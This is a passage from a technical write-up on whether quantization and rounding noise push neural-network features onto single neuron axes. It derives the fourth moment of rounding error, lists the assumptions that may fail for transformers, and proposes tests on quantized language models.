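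Even when features align with the axes, a coordinate can represent more than one feature, because two features can end up on the same axis by chance. If they have opposite signs, a nonlinear step at the output removes the interference, and training does not separate them. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, the expected number of these opposite-sign pairs is about $n^2/4m$, or 4 for 256 features and 4,096 neurons. Experiments with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons roughly matched this formula. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Lecomte and colleagues also observed the mechanism in trained models.

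This sharing is possible because the two features never appear together. In Shapes3D, every image has both a shape and a colour, so a latent that represents both must distinguish all their combinations.

Rounding with a shared scale depends on the largest activation rather than total activity, so the toy model does not predict its effect. The model does show that pressure during training can make the axes special in a layer where nothing else distinguishes them.

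### The shape of rounding noise

Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also cause unrelated features to share a neuron. Since rounding error resembles noise, it might push features toward the axes too. The following argument is inferred from a formula rather than from an experiment.

Suppose the next layer reads a feature with weights $w_k$, and each coordinate has independent, symmetric noise $e_k$ with variance $\sigma^2$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa$. The total error in the reading, $\sum_k w_ke_k$, has a variance of $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, which does not depend on the choice of axes. Its fourth moment can depend on them:

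$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k w_ke_k\Big)^4\Big] = \sigma^4\Big(3\lVert w\rVert^4 + \kappa\sum_k w_k^4\Big).$$

For a weight vector of a given length, the last sum is largest when only one weight is nonzero. Gaussian noise has $\kappa = 0$, so the choice of axes makes no difference. Uniform noise, the usual model of rounding error, has $\kappa = -1.2$, so reading the feature from one coordinate gives the smallest fourth moment and therefore fewer large errors. Heavy-tailed noise has a positive $\kappa$, so reading from one coordinate gives the largest fourth moment and more large errors.

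For example, uniform rounding error on a single coordinate never exceeds half a step. If the next layer reads the same feature from four coordinates with weights of 0.5 each, the error has the same variance but can reach a full step, and it exceeds 0.6 of a step about 3.4% of the time. A nonlinear operation that fails when the error is that large would work better if the feature were aligned with a single coordinate.

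Several of the assumptions are doubtful for transformers:

- **The loss must depend on the fourth moment.** Squared error after a linear layer depends only on the variance, so it gives no preference. Some later nonlinear step must make large errors especially costly.
- **The noise must keep the same size.** With a shared scale, moving a strong feature onto one axis can raise the peak and thus all the noise. In the earlier worked example, the formula for rounding error predicted 3.5 times as much variance on the original axes as after the Hadamard transform. That multiplies the fourth moment by about 12, whereas the uniform shape can lower it by at most 40%.
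- **The error must be roughly uniform.** In coarse INT4 rounding, many small activations become zero, and the error is then the activation itself with its sign reversed. If those activations have heavy tails, $\kappa$ can be positive and the predicted effect changes direction.
- **The pressure must be strong enough to matter.** A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a fourth moment only about 0.03% below the Gaussian value. A feature that starts out spread over the whole stream would therefore feel almost no pull toward any axis.

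Bricken and colleagues attribute the sparse activity in their noise-trained network to three implicit terms that the noise adds to the loss. These terms also lead neurons to specialize in high-variance features of the data.

### From autoencoders to transformers

The autoencoder results show that quantization during training can align features with coordinates, but several conditions that helped are missing in large language models. QLAE's decoder receives only the quantized latents. In a typical quantized transformer, the residual stream carries a more precise copy, so a later layer can still use information that one matrix's quantizer loses.

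The autoencoders also had 12 to 18 latents for six to nine factors, so every factor could have its own axis. Language models probably represent many more features than they have coordinates, and most of those features are absent from any given token. This weakens the argument that scarce levels discourage features from sharing a coordinate. Two factors with eight and four values need 32 levels if both are always present. If two features never occur together and have eight and four possible nonzero strengths, they need only 13 levels, including one for zero, so a coordinate could hold both with few extra levels.

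Most 4-bit formats for transformers also recompute their scales from the current token or block, so a peak again makes rounding coarser for the other values that share its scale. The closest counterpart to latent quantization in the earlier experiments is the 1-billion-parameter language model that Nrusimha and colleagues trained with learned clipping limits. Its 4-bit activations had 16 levels, which were the same for every token once training ended. To test whether the autoencoder result extends to language models, one could compare how well single coordinates predict known properties of the text in that model and in its unquantized counterpart. A model trained with clipping but no rounding would be a useful control.
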